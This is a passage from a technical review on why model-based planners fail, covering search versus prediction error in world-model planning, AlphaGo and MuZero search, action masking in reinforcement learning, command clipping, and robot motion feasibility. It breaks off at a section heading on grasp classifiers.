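*IMWM* reports such a test on two simulated tasks. In OGBench-Cube, a robot arm pushes a block to a target. In Two-Room, an agent goes through a doorway to a goal in the next room. The planner, CEM with the learned model of Maes and colleagues, draws 300 candidates in each of 30 rounds. The researchers replaced the model's predictor with the simulator, so each candidate's predicted outcome was the real one. They kept the same image encoder, number of candidates, replanning schedule and planning objective, which is again the distance to the goal image in image features.

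With exact predictions, the success rate on OGBench-Cube over 600 episodes rose from 66.2% to 76.8%, which removed just under a third of the failures. On Two-Room, it fell from 87.7% to 85.5%, a difference of 13 episodes that could be due to chance.

Another experiment made the opposite change, keeping the learned model and improving the search. The planner had a store of 3,000 short action sequences from demonstrations. At each planning step, it retrieved the sequence whose start and goal looked most like the current ones and centred CEM's first round on it. CEM normally centres its first round on not moving.

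| Planner | OGBench-Cube | Two-Room |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model, usual start | 66.2% | 87.7% |
| Exact dynamics, usual start | 76.8% | 85.5% |
| Learned model, start from a demonstration | 88.3% | 98.2% |
| Learned model, start from a demonstration, extra score | 94.7% | 99.2% |

The third row is the fairest comparison with exact dynamics, because it changes only the starting point of the search. On both tasks, a better starting point helped more than a perfect predictor. The last row is the complete IMWM planner, which also adds a learned score to the cost function for how well an action sequence suits the start and the goal. Its higher figures therefore don't come from better candidates alone.

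A bad starting point can also make planning worse. On Reacher, centring the search on a retrieved demonstration lowered success from 83.2% to 64.8%, and the complete planner turns retrieval off for that task.

### Why the planner failed with exact dynamics

The researchers logged 300 candidates at each of two planning steps per episode and checked whether any would have reached the goal. In 127 of the 139 failed OGBench-Cube episodes and 86 of the 87 failed Two-Room episodes, no candidate at either step would have reached it. When the log did contain a successful candidate, the cost function ranked a successful one first 95.6% of the time on OGBench-Cube and 99.6% on Two-Room. The paper concludes that the planner failed because it didn't find good candidates, since it ranked them well when it had them.

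This is strong evidence that wrong predictions weren't the problem, but the cost function may still have been at fault. The planner scores 9,000 candidates per planning step, and the log covers only 300 of them. When any of the 300 succeed, about 93% to 95% do, so the 300 probably come from a late round, when the search had already narrowed to one kind of plan. An earlier round may have contained a good plan that CEM dropped because the cost function rated it poorly.

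The Two-Room results give some reason to suspect this. With the learned model and the usual start, adding the extra score to the cost raised success from 87.7% to 98.8%. A cost that measures distance to the goal image may favour plans that stop at the wall, close to the goal but on the wrong side. The cost may therefore have caused some of these failures by misdirecting the search. Whether or not it did, a more accurate world model wouldn't have prevented them.

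The paper limits its conclusion to two tasks, one cost function and one search budget. The researchers left out PushT because they couldn't reliably restore its simulator between trials, and Reacher because the usual planner already did about as well as theirs. That left two tasks where better guidance could add a lot, and exact dynamics might help more on other tasks.

### A limit that a better model can't lift

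The paper also proves that a planner with an exact model can fail for lack of search. Suppose a plan consists of m numbers between 0 and 1, so that each plan is a point in an m-dimensional cube. A plan succeeds if it lies within a distance ε of a target point, which is equally likely to be anywhere in the cube. The exact model gives every successful plan a cost of zero and every other plan the same positive cost. A planner that tests n candidates and then picks a plan succeeds with a probability of at most

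$$(n+1)\,c_m\,\varepsilon^m$$

where c_m is the volume of an m-dimensional ball of radius 1.

The proof relies on the fact that a failed test shows only that the target isn't within ε of the candidate. Each test therefore covers a ball with a volume of at most c_m ε^m, and the final choice covers one more, even if the planner never tested it.

For m = 10 and ε = 0.2, a planner with 9,000 candidates succeeds at most 0.24% of the time. With a hundred times as many candidates, the limit rises to about 24%. For m = 5, the formula gives more than 1 at 9,000 candidates, so it sets no limit. The bound assumes that the model's predictions are perfect, so it doesn't depend on how the model makes them.

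This worst case, like that of Laidlaw and colleagues, gives the planner no sign of progress before it succeeds. The distance cost in the experiments does give such signs, so the bound doesn't predict how often CEM fails there. The bound does explain why a demonstration can help so much. A search that starts from a demonstration near the target isn't subject to the bound, because the demonstration provides information that the model's outputs don't.

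### Changing only the search

Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, kept the learned models and looked for failures that a different search would avoid. They define model error as the lowest failure rate that any planner could reach with the same model, cost and budget. The rest of a planner's failure rate is its search error. Nobody can try every planner, but one alternative is enough for a bound:

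$$E_{\text{search}} \ge F(P_0) - F(P_1), \qquad E_{\text{model}} \le F(P_1)$$

F(P₀) is the usual planner's failure rate, and F(P₁) is the alternative's. If the usual planner fails in 10% of episodes and the alternative fails in 4%, search error is at least 6 percentage points and model error is at most 4.

Yin and colleagues count a failure as search error if another planner avoids it. Their count can therefore include scoring failures, such as when a planner tries unfamiliar actions and chooses a plan that the model overrates. Their method doesn't need a working plan in advance, unlike the known-solution test of Jia and colleagues, but it doesn't diagnose individual episodes.

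The alternative planner corrects a mismatch between the actions the models are trained on and the actions CEM samples. The models predict five simulator steps at a time, so each prediction takes five actions as input. In the PushT training data, these five actions are usually similar, because a person or program pushing a block tends to keep pushing in the same direction. CEM draws the five actions independently, so they largely cancel out.

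If each action has a standard deviation of 1, the average of five independent draws has a standard deviation of 1/√5 ≈ 0.45, compared with 0.89 in the training data. Independent draws therefore rarely produce a plan that moves strongly in one direction throughout. A plan that averages at least 0.89 along one axis in each of five blocks of five actions appears about once in 150 million samples. If the planner instead draws one action per block and repeats it five times, such a plan appears about once in 4,400 samples.

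These figures are for CEM's first round. Later rounds can move gradually towards such a plan if partial progress lowers the cost. But refitting the distribution doesn't correct the mismatch, because CEM still draws the five actions separately, so the block averages still get only a fifth of the variance. Widening the distribution doesn't help much either, because giving the averages a standard deviation of 1 would make the individual actions vary around them with a standard deviation of 2.

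Yin and colleagues call the version with one draw per block rate-matched CEM. On PushT, it searches over 10 numbers per plan instead of 50. They tested it on PushT, Wall and PointMaze with DINO-WM, JEPA-WM and DDP-WM, a newer model that uses the same encoder and data as DINO-WM but a different predictor.

| World model | Episodes | Failures with usual CEM | Failures with rate-matched CEM |
|---|---|---|---|
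| DINO-WM | 450 | 28 | 10 |
| DDP-WM | 450 | 36 | 18 |
| JEPA-WM | 288 | 71 | 33 |
| Total | 1,188 | 135 | 61 |

With the same models, costs and budgets, the new planner avoided 55% of the failures, so search error accounts for at least that share in this sample. The lower bound at 95% confidence is 38%. Failures fell from 70 to 18 on the navigation tasks, Wall and PointMaze, and from 65 to 43 on PushT. The remaining 61 failures could be of either kind, because a better planner might avoid some of them.

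On Wall, DINO-WM failed 13 times with the usual planner. Switching to a planner that searches better removed 11 of these failures, while switching to DDP-WM's predictor instead removed 2.

### A restriction that helps the search

Rate-matched CEM is itself a strict filter on plans, since it can't produce one in which the action changes within a block. It works because the plans this excludes are rarely needed. When Yin and colleagues took 21 recorded PushT sequences and replaced each block of actions with its average, all 21 still reached the intended state.

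But excluding the uneven plans wasn't enough alone. In a test with DDP-WM, the restricted planner started with a smaller spread, so that its block averages varied only as much as those of usual CEM. It then failed 44 times, compared with 36 for usual CEM and 18 for the restricted planner with its normal spread. The gain therefore depended on searching more widely among sustained movements.

The planner also didn't need the restriction for the whole search. In another PushT experiment with DDP-WM, it followed the restriction for the first 15 rounds and varied every action separately for the last 15. It succeeded 91.3% of the time, compared with 90.7% with the restriction throughout and 87.3% without it. This fits the view that a filter can guide the early part of a search and then be removed, although here the filter had excluded little that the planner needed.

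Wider exploration helped a planner called NG on one task and hurt it on another. NG carries out the single candidate with the best score, whereas CEM carries out the average of its best candidates. With JEPA-WM, repeating actions raised NG's successes on Wall from 35 to 54 out of 96 but lowered them on PushT from 52 to 34. In a sample of 24 PushT tasks, 35% of the repeated five-step movements went beyond the range of the training data, and the real cost of the chosen plans was typically four times the predicted cost. An exact model would have prevented the search from choosing plans on the basis of these underestimates. Better search and better prediction therefore can't always substitute for each other.

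### Larger budgets and replanning

*Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* varies the search budget and the amount of replanning separately. The planner either makes one plan for the whole episode or makes a new plan after every five simulator steps, six times in all. The table gives the success rates with JEPA-WM over 144 episodes per task.

| Task | One plan, 320 candidates | One plan, 9,000 candidates | Six plans, 320 candidates each | Six plans, 9,000 candidates each |
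|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 61.8% | 77.1% | 89.6% | 91.0% |
| PushT | 12.5% | 67.4% | 36.1% | 68.1% |
| Wall | 27.1% | 73.6% | 54.9% | 87.5% |

On PushT and Wall, the small search usually had no good plan to choose. When the planner made only one plan, the last round of the small search contained a successful candidate in 26% of PushT episodes and 36% of Wall episodes. The larger search raised these figures to 69% and 84%. On PointMaze, the small search had a successful candidate in its last round in 90% of episodes, but the candidate with the best score worked in only 56%. New observations helped more there, as six small plans did better than one large plan that used almost five times as many candidates as the six combined.

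Replanning also increases the total amount of search. In a fairer comparison on PushT, a single plan used the same 1,920 candidates as the six small plans combined, by drawing 384 per round instead of 64. It succeeded in 48.6% of episodes, compared with 36.1% for the six plans, so at this budget searching more widely at the start helped more than replanning.

More rounds may not help as much as more candidates per round. *IMWM* doubled the rounds from 30 to 60 for the usual planner with the learned model. Success rose from 66% to 68% on a set of 50 OGBench-Cube episodes and stayed at 90% on a set of 50 Two-Room episodes. These tasks differ from PushT, and 30 rounds is already a lot, but the result fits CEM's tendency to settle around its early samples.

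Yin and colleagues found that replanning makes up for some poor searches. In 600 Wall and PointMaze episodes with DINO-WM and DDP-WM, the usual CEM was still failing in 179 after one plan and in 33 after three. Rate-matched CEM was still failing in 110 after one plan and in 19 after two. An evaluation that reports only the final success rate can therefore hide how often the search misses a good plan.

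Exact predictions would help the planner choose much more on some tasks than on others. The September 2026 study rescored the small search's last candidates using the images they actually led to. It graded the top choice on a scale where 0 means always picking the best candidate and 1 means doing no better than a random pick. With JEPA-WM on PointMaze, rescoring improved the figure from 0.61 to 0.06, but on PushT only from 0.58 to 0.53. An exact model would therefore fix most of the selection problem on PointMaze, but on PushT the distance between images would still be a poor guide to which candidate is best.

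### Chess programs and the missing move

The rules of chess and Go specify exactly what each move does, so a program that uses them always predicts the resulting board correctly. It can still make mistakes by ignoring a move or misjudging the position it leads to.

In 1950, Claude Shannon distinguished chess programs that examine every legal move from those that examine only plausible ones. Early computers were so slow that many programmers chose the second kind. In the late 1950s, Alex Bernstein's program for the IBM 704 considered seven moves in each position and looked four moves ahead, two for each side. That makes 7⁴ = 2,401 lines of play, compared with about 1.5 million if each position has 35 legal moves. But if the right move wasn't one of the seven, the program couldn't play it.

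In 1973, David Slate and Larry Atkin rewrote their selective program at Northwestern University to examine every legal move, and a later version won the 1977 world computer championship. Faster computers and alpha-beta pruning, which skips a move only after showing that it can't affect the decision, made this practical. In the best case, a program using alpha-beta has to evaluate 35² + 35² − 1 = 2,449 final positions to look four moves ahead. That is about as many as Bernstein's filter left, but without the risk of omitting the best move.

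To come near this best case, the program has to examine the strongest moves first. Programmers therefore still valued knowledge about plausible moves, but now used it to order moves instead of excluding them. Filters remained attractive because a selective program can use the same pruning and look even further ahead. Modern chess engines use a filter that the search can reverse. They examine unpromising moves less deeply, then search a move again at full depth if it scores better than expected.

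### AlphaGo and move 78

Go has too many legal moves for the methods that worked in chess. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used a neural network to give every legal move a probability, and its tree search mostly explored the likely ones. In March 2016, it beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one, as DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis reported in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016). It lost the fourth game after Lee's 78th move, in which he unexpectedly placed a stone between AlphaGo's.

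According to Uberdude in the Go forum discussion *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, Hassabis said in an interview that AlphaGo had put the chance of the wedge below 1 in 10,000. The figure is second-hand, and Uberdude is only guessing that it came from the network that guides the search.

The selection rule of a later DeepMind program, MuZero, shows what such a low probability does to a search. AlphaGo's rule was similar. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give it as

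$$Q(s,a) + P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}\left(1.25+\ln\frac{N(s)+19{,}653}{19{,}652}\right)$$

P(s,a) is the network's probability for the move, and the other symbols mean the same as in UCT. Unlike UCT, this rule can leave a move with low P(s,a) untried for a long time.

Suppose an untried move has an average score of zero and the leading move has a total of 0.1. If the network gives the untried move a probability of 0.01, the search first tries it after about 64 visits to the position. If the probability is 0.0001, the search first tries it after about 105,000 visits, but MuZero runs only 800 simulations per move in board games.

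It is less clear that AlphaGo lost because of this. *Human outsmarts AI* reproduces messages in which Hassabis wrote that AlphaGo made its mistake on move 79, its reply to Lee. Lee had already played his move by then, so its low probability could no longer keep it out of the search, although AlphaGo may have had little earlier analysis to reuse. The program still put its chance of winning at about 70% at move 79, and this estimate collapsed only around move 87. AlphaGo had therefore also scored the position wrongly, even though it had the exact rules.

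AlphaGo may have had a good reply to move 78. In June 2016, Aja Huang of the AlphaGo team said the team had fixed the weakness and the program would now keep its advantage after that move. In the game, AlphaGo may have given a good reply too low a probability or too low a score, so the game is only weak evidence for either cause.

### MuZero's learned model and the real one

MuZero isn't given the rules of the games it plays, so it learns a model that predicts rewards, good moves and the likely result. Its predecessor AlphaZero searches with the real rules, so Schrittwieser and colleagues could compare search using a learned model with search using an exact one. They trained both programs on Go with about 0.1 seconds of search per move, then tested them with up to 10 seconds. MuZero matched AlphaZero even in the longest searches.

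MuZero also managed this with less help from the rules in choosing moves. AlphaZero removes illegal moves everywhere in its search tree, while MuZero removes them only at the root. Deeper in the tree, MuZero relies on its network having learned to give illegal moves little probability, which was evidently enough to keep them from using up the search.

An exact model therefore gave no visible advantage in Go, but each program had its own highly trained network to guide the search. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) found that MuZero benefits from planning mostly during training, when the search provides better moves for the network to learn from. By test time, the network had already learned much of what the search had found. The comparison in Go can't show how well planning with either model would work if the search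 were poorly guided.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested this by changing the model and the search's guidance separately. The researchers trained MuZero agents to balance a pole, land a spacecraft and play the video game Breakout. Each agent then planned with either its learned model or the real simulator, and its search either followed the network's action probabilities or treated all actions as equally likely. The researchers also replaced the network's estimates of future reward with random play in the model, so that those estimates couldn't hide the model's errors.

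Without guidance, search with the learned model failed completely on the spacecraft and Breakout tasks. It worked to some extent on the pole task but did much worse than search with the simulator, which could make up for the lack of guidance by running more simulations. This is good evidence for the view that the world model matters most. These tasks have only a few actions per step, so an unguided search can cover a useful share of the options, and prediction accuracy becomes the main limit.

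The network's guidance also improved the predictions the planner relied on. The learned model was most accurate for actions the agent often took in training, and the network steered the search towards those actions. On the pole task, He and colleagues measured smaller prediction errors when the network guided the search. Restricting the actions can therefore reduce scoring failures as well as the amount of search needed.

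### When a poor proposal amounts to a wrong affordance

At a fixed search budget, a poor proposal distribution can harm planning as much as an omission, because in both cases the planner never tries a plan it needs. The *IMWM* and rate-matched CEM results therefore support the Google DeepMind paper's central claim that a planner can fail because of its choice of candidates, however good its model is.

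These examples don't show that a mistaken judgement about which actions are possible caused the failures. CEM samples actions from a Gaussian distribution, which doesn't represent such judgements. On PushT, each individual action was still likely to be sampled, but a series of similar actions was rare. In the terms of Khetarpal and colleagues, the planner lacked a skill such as "keep pushing this way for five steps", and rate-matched CEM supplied it. AlphaGo's failure is closer to an affordance error, because the low probability its network gave Lee's move was a learned estimate of whether the move was worth considering.

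A larger budget can help a planner find plans it is unlikely to sample, but not plans it excludes. Even for the unlikely plans, the budget may have to be enormous. In the example of a steady push through five blocks, usual CEM would have only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of drawing such a plan in the first round, even with 30,000 samples instead of 300. Drawing one action per block gives a chance of about 1 in 15 with just 300 samples.

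## What wrong action masks do in reinforcement learning

An action mask forbids some actions outright instead of making them rare. Masks are common in reinforcement learning because many games and machines have far more actions than make sense at a given moment. Most studies of masks involve policies, networks that choose an action directly from the state without simulating what follows. A policy learner is limited by its training experience rather than by a budget of simulated trials, so these results apply only partly to planning.

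### How a mask changes what a policy learns

A policy network gives each action a raw score z, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

To exclude an action, the program replaces the action's score with a large negative number, such as −100 million, before applying this formula. The action's probability is then practically zero, and the agent samples from the other actions.

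The mask also changes training. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) give an example in which an agent has four equally likely actions, tries the first, and receives a reward of 1. Without a mask, the update raises the first action's score by 0.75 and lowers each of the others by 0.25. If a mask excludes the third action, the update raises the first score by 0.67, lowers the second and fourth by 0.33, and leaves the third unchanged. They prove that this is still a correct policy gradient, meaning that it moves the masked policy towards higher expected reward.

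The agent learns nothing directly about an action that the mask excludes, so if the mask is wrong to exclude it, no amount of training in that state will reveal the error.

Huang and Ontañón tested correct masks in µRTS, a small strategy game in which the agent had to send a worker to collect resources. The agent selects a unit by its square on the map, and usually only two squares hold a unit it can command, so on a large map a randomly chosen square is almost always invalid. Some agents trained with a mask, and others received a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid action. A score of 40 means the agent solved the task.

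| Map | Chance that a random unit choice is valid | Score with mask | Best score with a penalty | Score when the mask is removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 12.5% | 40 | 40 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 2% | 40 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.8% | 40 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.3% | 40 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

Agents penalized for impossible actions rarely found any reward to learn from on the larger maps. The mask solved this problem even though it covered only which unit to command and which to attack, so the agent could still give a unit an impossible order. These false inclusions didn't prevent learning, presumably because there were few enough for the agent to discover by trial and error.

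### How training without a mask suppresses valid actions

An agent without a mask can also learn to avoid an action before reaching the place where it needs that action. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a corridor that ends in a staircase. The action "descend" does nothing in the corridor, so each update there lowers its score. The network uses the same parameters for the corridor and the staircase, so the score usually falls at the staircase too, even though the agent has never been there.

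Their theorem puts an upper limit on the action's probability at the staircase, s*, after T training steps:

$$\pi_T(a\mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}$$

Here n is the number of actions, all equally likely at the start, and K_T sums the suppression from each step. A step adds more when the learning rate is higher, the action does worse in the visited states, or the network represents those states and s* more similarly. The theorem applies only until the agent first reaches s*. It also requires that the invalid action is always worse than some valid one, and that updates in visited states lower the action's score at s* overall.

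With 43 actions, the probability starts at about 0.023, and a K_T of 5.4 lowers the limit to about 0.0001. The decay is exponential in K_T but not necessarily in the number of training steps. Each step's contribution to K_T is proportional to the action's current probability in the visited states, so it shrinks as the action becomes rarer there.

Many training methods add an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the choice of actions random. In theory, this stops an action's probability from falling to zero, but the guaranteed minimum can be too small to offer any practical protection. For example, it is e^(−10,000) if the largest reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and the weight of the bonus is 0.01.

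The proof assumes that the network's features stay fixed while the agent learns. In practice they change, but the experiments show the same pattern. In Craftax, which has 43 actions, the probability of "descend" at staircases fell below 0.0001 within 50 million frames and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames. It recovered only after the agent visited staircases often enough to relearn the action's value.

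Suppression did less lasting damage than one might expect from these figures. Across three network designs, agents trained with a correct mask finished with Craftax scores 4% to 13% higher than agents trained without one. In Craftax-Classic, an earlier version of the game, the difference ranged from −2% to 3%. Suppression therefore mainly wasted training time in these tests, though with a smaller training budget, training might have ended before the agent recovered.

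Zabounidis and colleagues didn't train agents with imperfect masks. Their theorem suggests that a false inclusion would cause the same problem for the action it admits, because the agent would try that action where it fails and the penalty could spread to states where it works. An omission instead blocks direct updates for the excluded action, so that action's score may stay moderate, but its probability is zero while the mask is in place.

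### Taking the mask away or predicting it

A mask may be available in a simulator but not on the machine that runs the policy. In µRTS, removing the mask after training lowered the agent's score by 16% to 57%, and on larger maps the agent often tried to command units that didn't exist. In Craftax, Zabounidis and colleagues found that an agent trained with the true mask scored 45.6 with it and −0.9 without it.

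The proposed explanation is that the mask removes any need for the network to learn when an action is valid. In the masked agent, the network's features for states where an action was valid and states where it was invalid had a correlation of about 0.8 or more. To address this, a second training task had the network also predict which actions were valid. This lowered the correlation to about 0.4 and gave the agent a learned mask to use when the true one was missing.

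The agent's scores depended heavily on which errors the predictor avoided. One version concentrated on the labels that were hardest to predict and treated all actions alike. The other also gave more weight to actions for which a wrong label would change the agent's behaviour more. The table shows Craftax scores for the best-performing network design.

| Training | Score with the true mask | Score without the true mask |
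|---|---|---|
| No mask | not needed | 43.9 |
| True mask only | 45.6 | −0.9 |
| True mask, all actions weighted alike | 45.0 | 21.2 |
| True mask, weighted by effect on behaviour | 48.8 | 43.2 |

The second predictor worked about as well as never having used a mask. Its labels were 99% accurate, which means an average of 0.43 wrong labels per state with 43 actions. These errors must have fallen mostly on actions that mattered little, but the agent still lost 11% of its score when it switched from the true mask to the predicted one.

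### When a stricter mask helps and when it hurts

Stappert and colleagues varied the strictness of a mask. In one of their tasks, an agent has to keep a building's electricity load below 1.24 for a day, divided into 96 periods of 15 minutes. It can turn off the air conditioning in at most three periods, and the mask allows this only when the forecast load for the next period is at or above a threshold. At the end of the day, the agent receives +1 if the load stayed below 1.24 and −1 otherwise.

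The researchers trained a policy for a million steps with each threshold and tested it on 100 days. They also added random errors to the forecasts.

| Standard deviation of forecast error | No mask, or threshold of 0.20 to 0.60 | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 1.00 | Threshold 1.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 0% | 46% | 74% | 85% |
| 0.20 | 0% | 23% | 31% | 61% |
| 0.30 | 0% | 17% | 23% | 48% |
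| 0.40 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 34% |

An untrained agent choosing at random turns off the air conditioning every other period on average, so it uses up its three chances in about an hour and a half, long before most of the day's load has occurred. A loose mask probably still let the agent waste its chances, so it never earned the reward it needed to learn from.

The success rate never fell as the mask tightened across this range of thresholds. This is somewhat surprising, because forecast errors make a strict mask exclude actions the agent needs. If the true load is 1.30 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.40, a threshold of 1.20 would block a needed action about 40% of the time, compared with 23% for a threshold of 1.00. The stricter mask still doubled the success rate, from 17% to 34%. In this task, preventing wasted actions mattered more than keeping every needed action available.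 The success rate would have to fall at some much higher threshold, since a mask that never allows the action is useless.

Masks did hurt performance in another task, where the agent decided how much stock to order. The researchers built two masks from a standard rule, which is to order enough to bring the stock, including deliveries on the way, up to a fixed level. One mask allowed only orders within 10 units of the rule's amount, and the other allowed only orders at least as large as that amount. The rule is close to optimal when running out of stock is very expensive. When a lost sale cost no more than storing an item for one period, the rule was a poor guide, and the masks raised average costs by about 4% if delivery times were fixed and by 9% and 16% if they varied. When a lost sale cost four times as much, the same masks lowered costs by 2% to 5%.

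A price change made a mask wrong about which orders the agent should consider, although every order was still possible. The damage was moderate because the masks always left a reasonable order available.

### Masks in MuZero's search tree

In a tree search, masking a move removes its branch. MuZero masks illegal moves only at the root, which is the actual position on the board, and relies on its network to make them unlikely deeper in the tree. Schrittwieser and colleagues train the network to predict how the search at each real position divided its visits among the moves. Masked illegal moves get no visits, so the network learns to give them very low probabilities, including in positions that occur only within the search.

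The same process would spread the error if the root mask wrongly excluded a legal move. The search would never visit that move at the root, and training would push its probability towards zero deeper in the tree as well. Correcting the mask later would make the move available at the root again, but the network would still initially give it a very low probability. Schrittwieser and colleagues didn't test wrong masks, so this is an inference from how the program learns.

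MuZero can learn with a very small search budget if no useful action is masked. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, it learned an effective policy with six simulations per move during training. That is too few to try every available action, but training can gradually change which actions the search tries first. More simulations still gave much better results.

### Commands that the environment clips

With continuous actions, a planner can propose a command larger than the machine can carry out. Many environments then clip the command, replacing each number outside the limits with the nearest allowed value. If the planner scores the original command, it evaluates a plan that the agent won't carry out.

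Ren, Gu and colleagues (2026) examined this in *FlexiWorld*, using a planner and a learned world model on Two-Room, the task of reaching a goal through a doorway. A network proposes a plan, and a version of CEM then searches over random adjustments to it. When the researchers made the adjustments four times as large as usual as a stress test, an average of 19.75% of the numbers in the chosen plans were outside the environment's limits.

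The search produced at least one successful candidate in 1,775 of 1,800 evaluations, but the first plan the planner chose worked in only 878. In 667 evaluations, the search replaced the network's original plan, which would have succeeded, with one that failed. Of these replacements, 605 ran into a wall. In one case, the search lowered the predicted cost from 4.92 to 3.80, but the new plan never came closer than 57 pixels to the goal, when it needed to come within 16.

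The researchers then clipped every candidate before scoring it and changed nothing else. They measured the effect with the usual procedure, in which the planner may make a second plan if the first fails.

| Distance to the goal | Success when scoring original commands | Success when scoring clipped commands | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 steps | 78.11% | 94.44% | 75% |
| 100 steps | 69.33% | 90.89% | 70% |

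The mismatch therefore explains about 70% to 75% of the failures that remained after a second plan. The correction also brought the planner's success rates nearly back up to the 96.22% and 91.78% it achieved with adjustments of the usual size. Ren and colleagues don't report how many first plans succeeded after the correction, so the share of first-plan failures due to clipping is unknown.

This was a false inclusion that led to scoring failures. The planner's candidates included good plans, but also oversized commands that the agent couldn't carry out, and the learned model made some of these look better. If the planner had used the simulator as its world model, its predictions would have included the effect of clipping, and the oversized commands would only have taken up places among the candidates.

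Clipping can also change a command's direction. If each component is limited to between −1 and 1, clipping changes the movement (3, 0.5) to (1, 0.5), and its angle from about 9 degrees to 27 degrees. Stolz and colleagues propose masks for continuous actions that avoid this. One of them, the ray mask, shrinks each action towards the centre of the allowed set, so its direction from the centre stays the same. Another sets the probability density to zero outside the allowed set. In their tests, agents with these masks learned faster and reached higher rewards than agents without one. However, the tests involved only policy learning, and the researchers chose tasks where they could compute the allowed set.

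### Learning an unknown mask

Sometimes nobody can supply a correct mask in advance. In building design, for example, each action might change the current plan, and checking whether the result meets the project's requirements might take a long simulation. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, study a planner that has to discover such a mask by trying actions. In the main version of the problem, the planner is given the reward and effect of every valid action, so it has an exact model of everything except which actions are valid. An invalid action ends the episode with no further reward.

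They assume that each state-action pair has d known features, and that a weighted sum of these is positive if the action is valid and negative if it isn't. The planner doesn't know the weights, but each attempt reveals the exact sum, which gives one linear equation in the d unknown weights. So d attempts with linearly independent features are enough to work out the whole mask. Assuming that attempts reveal exact sums is generous, because a real failure usually shows only that the action didn't work.

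Reboul and colleagues measure the cost of learning as regret, the total reward that the planner loses compared with an agent that knows the mask. If an episode has H steps with a reward of at most 1 each, they prove that for some tasks the worst-case expected regret after T episodes is at least

$$\frac{H}{4}\min\{T,\,d-1\}$$

whichever method the planner uses. The proof uses a task like a room with many doors, only one of which opens. Every wrong choice costs the planner the whole episode, and failing at one door doesn't indicate which other door is right. With 100 doors and 10 steps per episode, the formula gives a minimum of 250 after 100 episodes, and a direct count for this task gives an average of at least 495.

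An optimistic planner assumes the most favourable mask that fits everything it has seen. It either does as well as possible or discovers that an action is invalid. Its regret is at most H × min{T, d}, so no method can improve on its worst case by more than a factor of about four. But it can be wasteful in tasks that offer a more efficient way to gather information.

Suppose ten of the 100 doors lead to a side path, one leads directly to the full reward, and the rest don't open. The side path gives almost as much reward as the best route, and at its end the planner can test any of the doors. Testing a door at the start risks all 10 units of reward, but a wrong choice at the end of the side path loses only 2 units compared with the best route. The optimistic planner reaches the side path only by chance, because it treats each untested door as one that might lead straight to the full reward.

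Reboul and colleagues' alternative plans its exploration. It looks for the route with the lowest price

$$\lambda=\frac{V_{\text{best}}-R_{\text{before}}}{P_{\text{test}}}$$

V_best is the highest reward that any mask still consistent with the evidence would allow, R_before is the reward the planner expects to collect before it tries an uncertain action, and P_test is the probability that it gets to try one. Testing a door incurs a loss of 10 at the start and 2 at the end of the side path, so the planner tests doors there once it has found the path. With the numbers above, its average regret is roughly 160, compared with about 450 for the optimistic planner.

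This example was designed to favour planned exploration. On 1,000 small random tasks with 10 states and 5 actions, the two methods did about equally well when they started with no knowledge of the mask, though planned exploration did slightly better when there were more features.

Planned exploration had a clearer advantage when the planner had a slightly outdated mask. Both methods started from all masks within a fixed distance of the old one, rather than trusting or discarding it, and could rule out an action only if every mask in that range excluded it. This greatly reduced regret for both methods. Planned exploration did better in all but the smallest tasks because it could use known valid actions to reach uncertain ones efficiently. Its advantage shrank as the range widened, but it accumulated over successive mask changes.

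The range must be wide enough to include the new mask. If the mask has changed more than the planner allows for, the planner may treat a valid action as certainly invalid and never try it, as can happen with a fixed mask.

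## How often robots misjudge what they can do, and what it costs

A wrong judgement about which actions are possible can ruin a plan, but this matters in practice only if real systems make such errors often enough. Robotics has some of the best measurements of these errors, because researchers have trained classifiers to predict whether an arm can make a movement, which is slow to check directly.

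### Why impossible movements take the most time

A robot that tidies a kitchen has to decide which objects to move and in what order, and it has to move its arm without hitting anything. Task and motion planning combines these two problems. *Integrated Task and Motion Planning* (Garrett, Chitnis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that has to put a pot on a stove. A symbolic planner first produces a plan skeleton: go to the pot, pick it up, carry it to the stove and put it down. The skeleton leaves open the grasp, the pot's exact position on the burner and the path of the arm. The planner then looks for values for these that avoid collisions at every step. If a kettle is on the burner, no such values exist, and the robot needs a new skeleton that moves the kettle first.

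Many planners look for a path by sampling arm positions at random and trying to connect them. If a path exists, the chance of missing it usually falls towards zero as the planner keeps sampling. If there is no path, the planner runs until it reaches its limit without showing that the movement is impossible. *An Incremental Sampling and Segmentation-Based Approach for Motion Planning Infeasibility* (2025) describes earlier methods that can prove that no path exists, but researchers have demonstrated them only on robots with up to five degrees of freedom, while many industrial arms have seven.

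Ansari, Arthi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Motion Feasibility from Point Clouds in Cluttered Environments*, measured planning times for a simulated seven-jointed arm reaching for objects on a crowded table. The planner took 67 milliseconds on average when the arm could reach the grasp and 754 milliseconds when it couldn't. Only about 24% of the candidate grasps were feasible, so a planner that checked them all would spend roughly 97% of its time on grasps that don't work. These grasps are false inclusions, and they take up planning time even though the planner always detects that they fail.

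### A classifier for grasps

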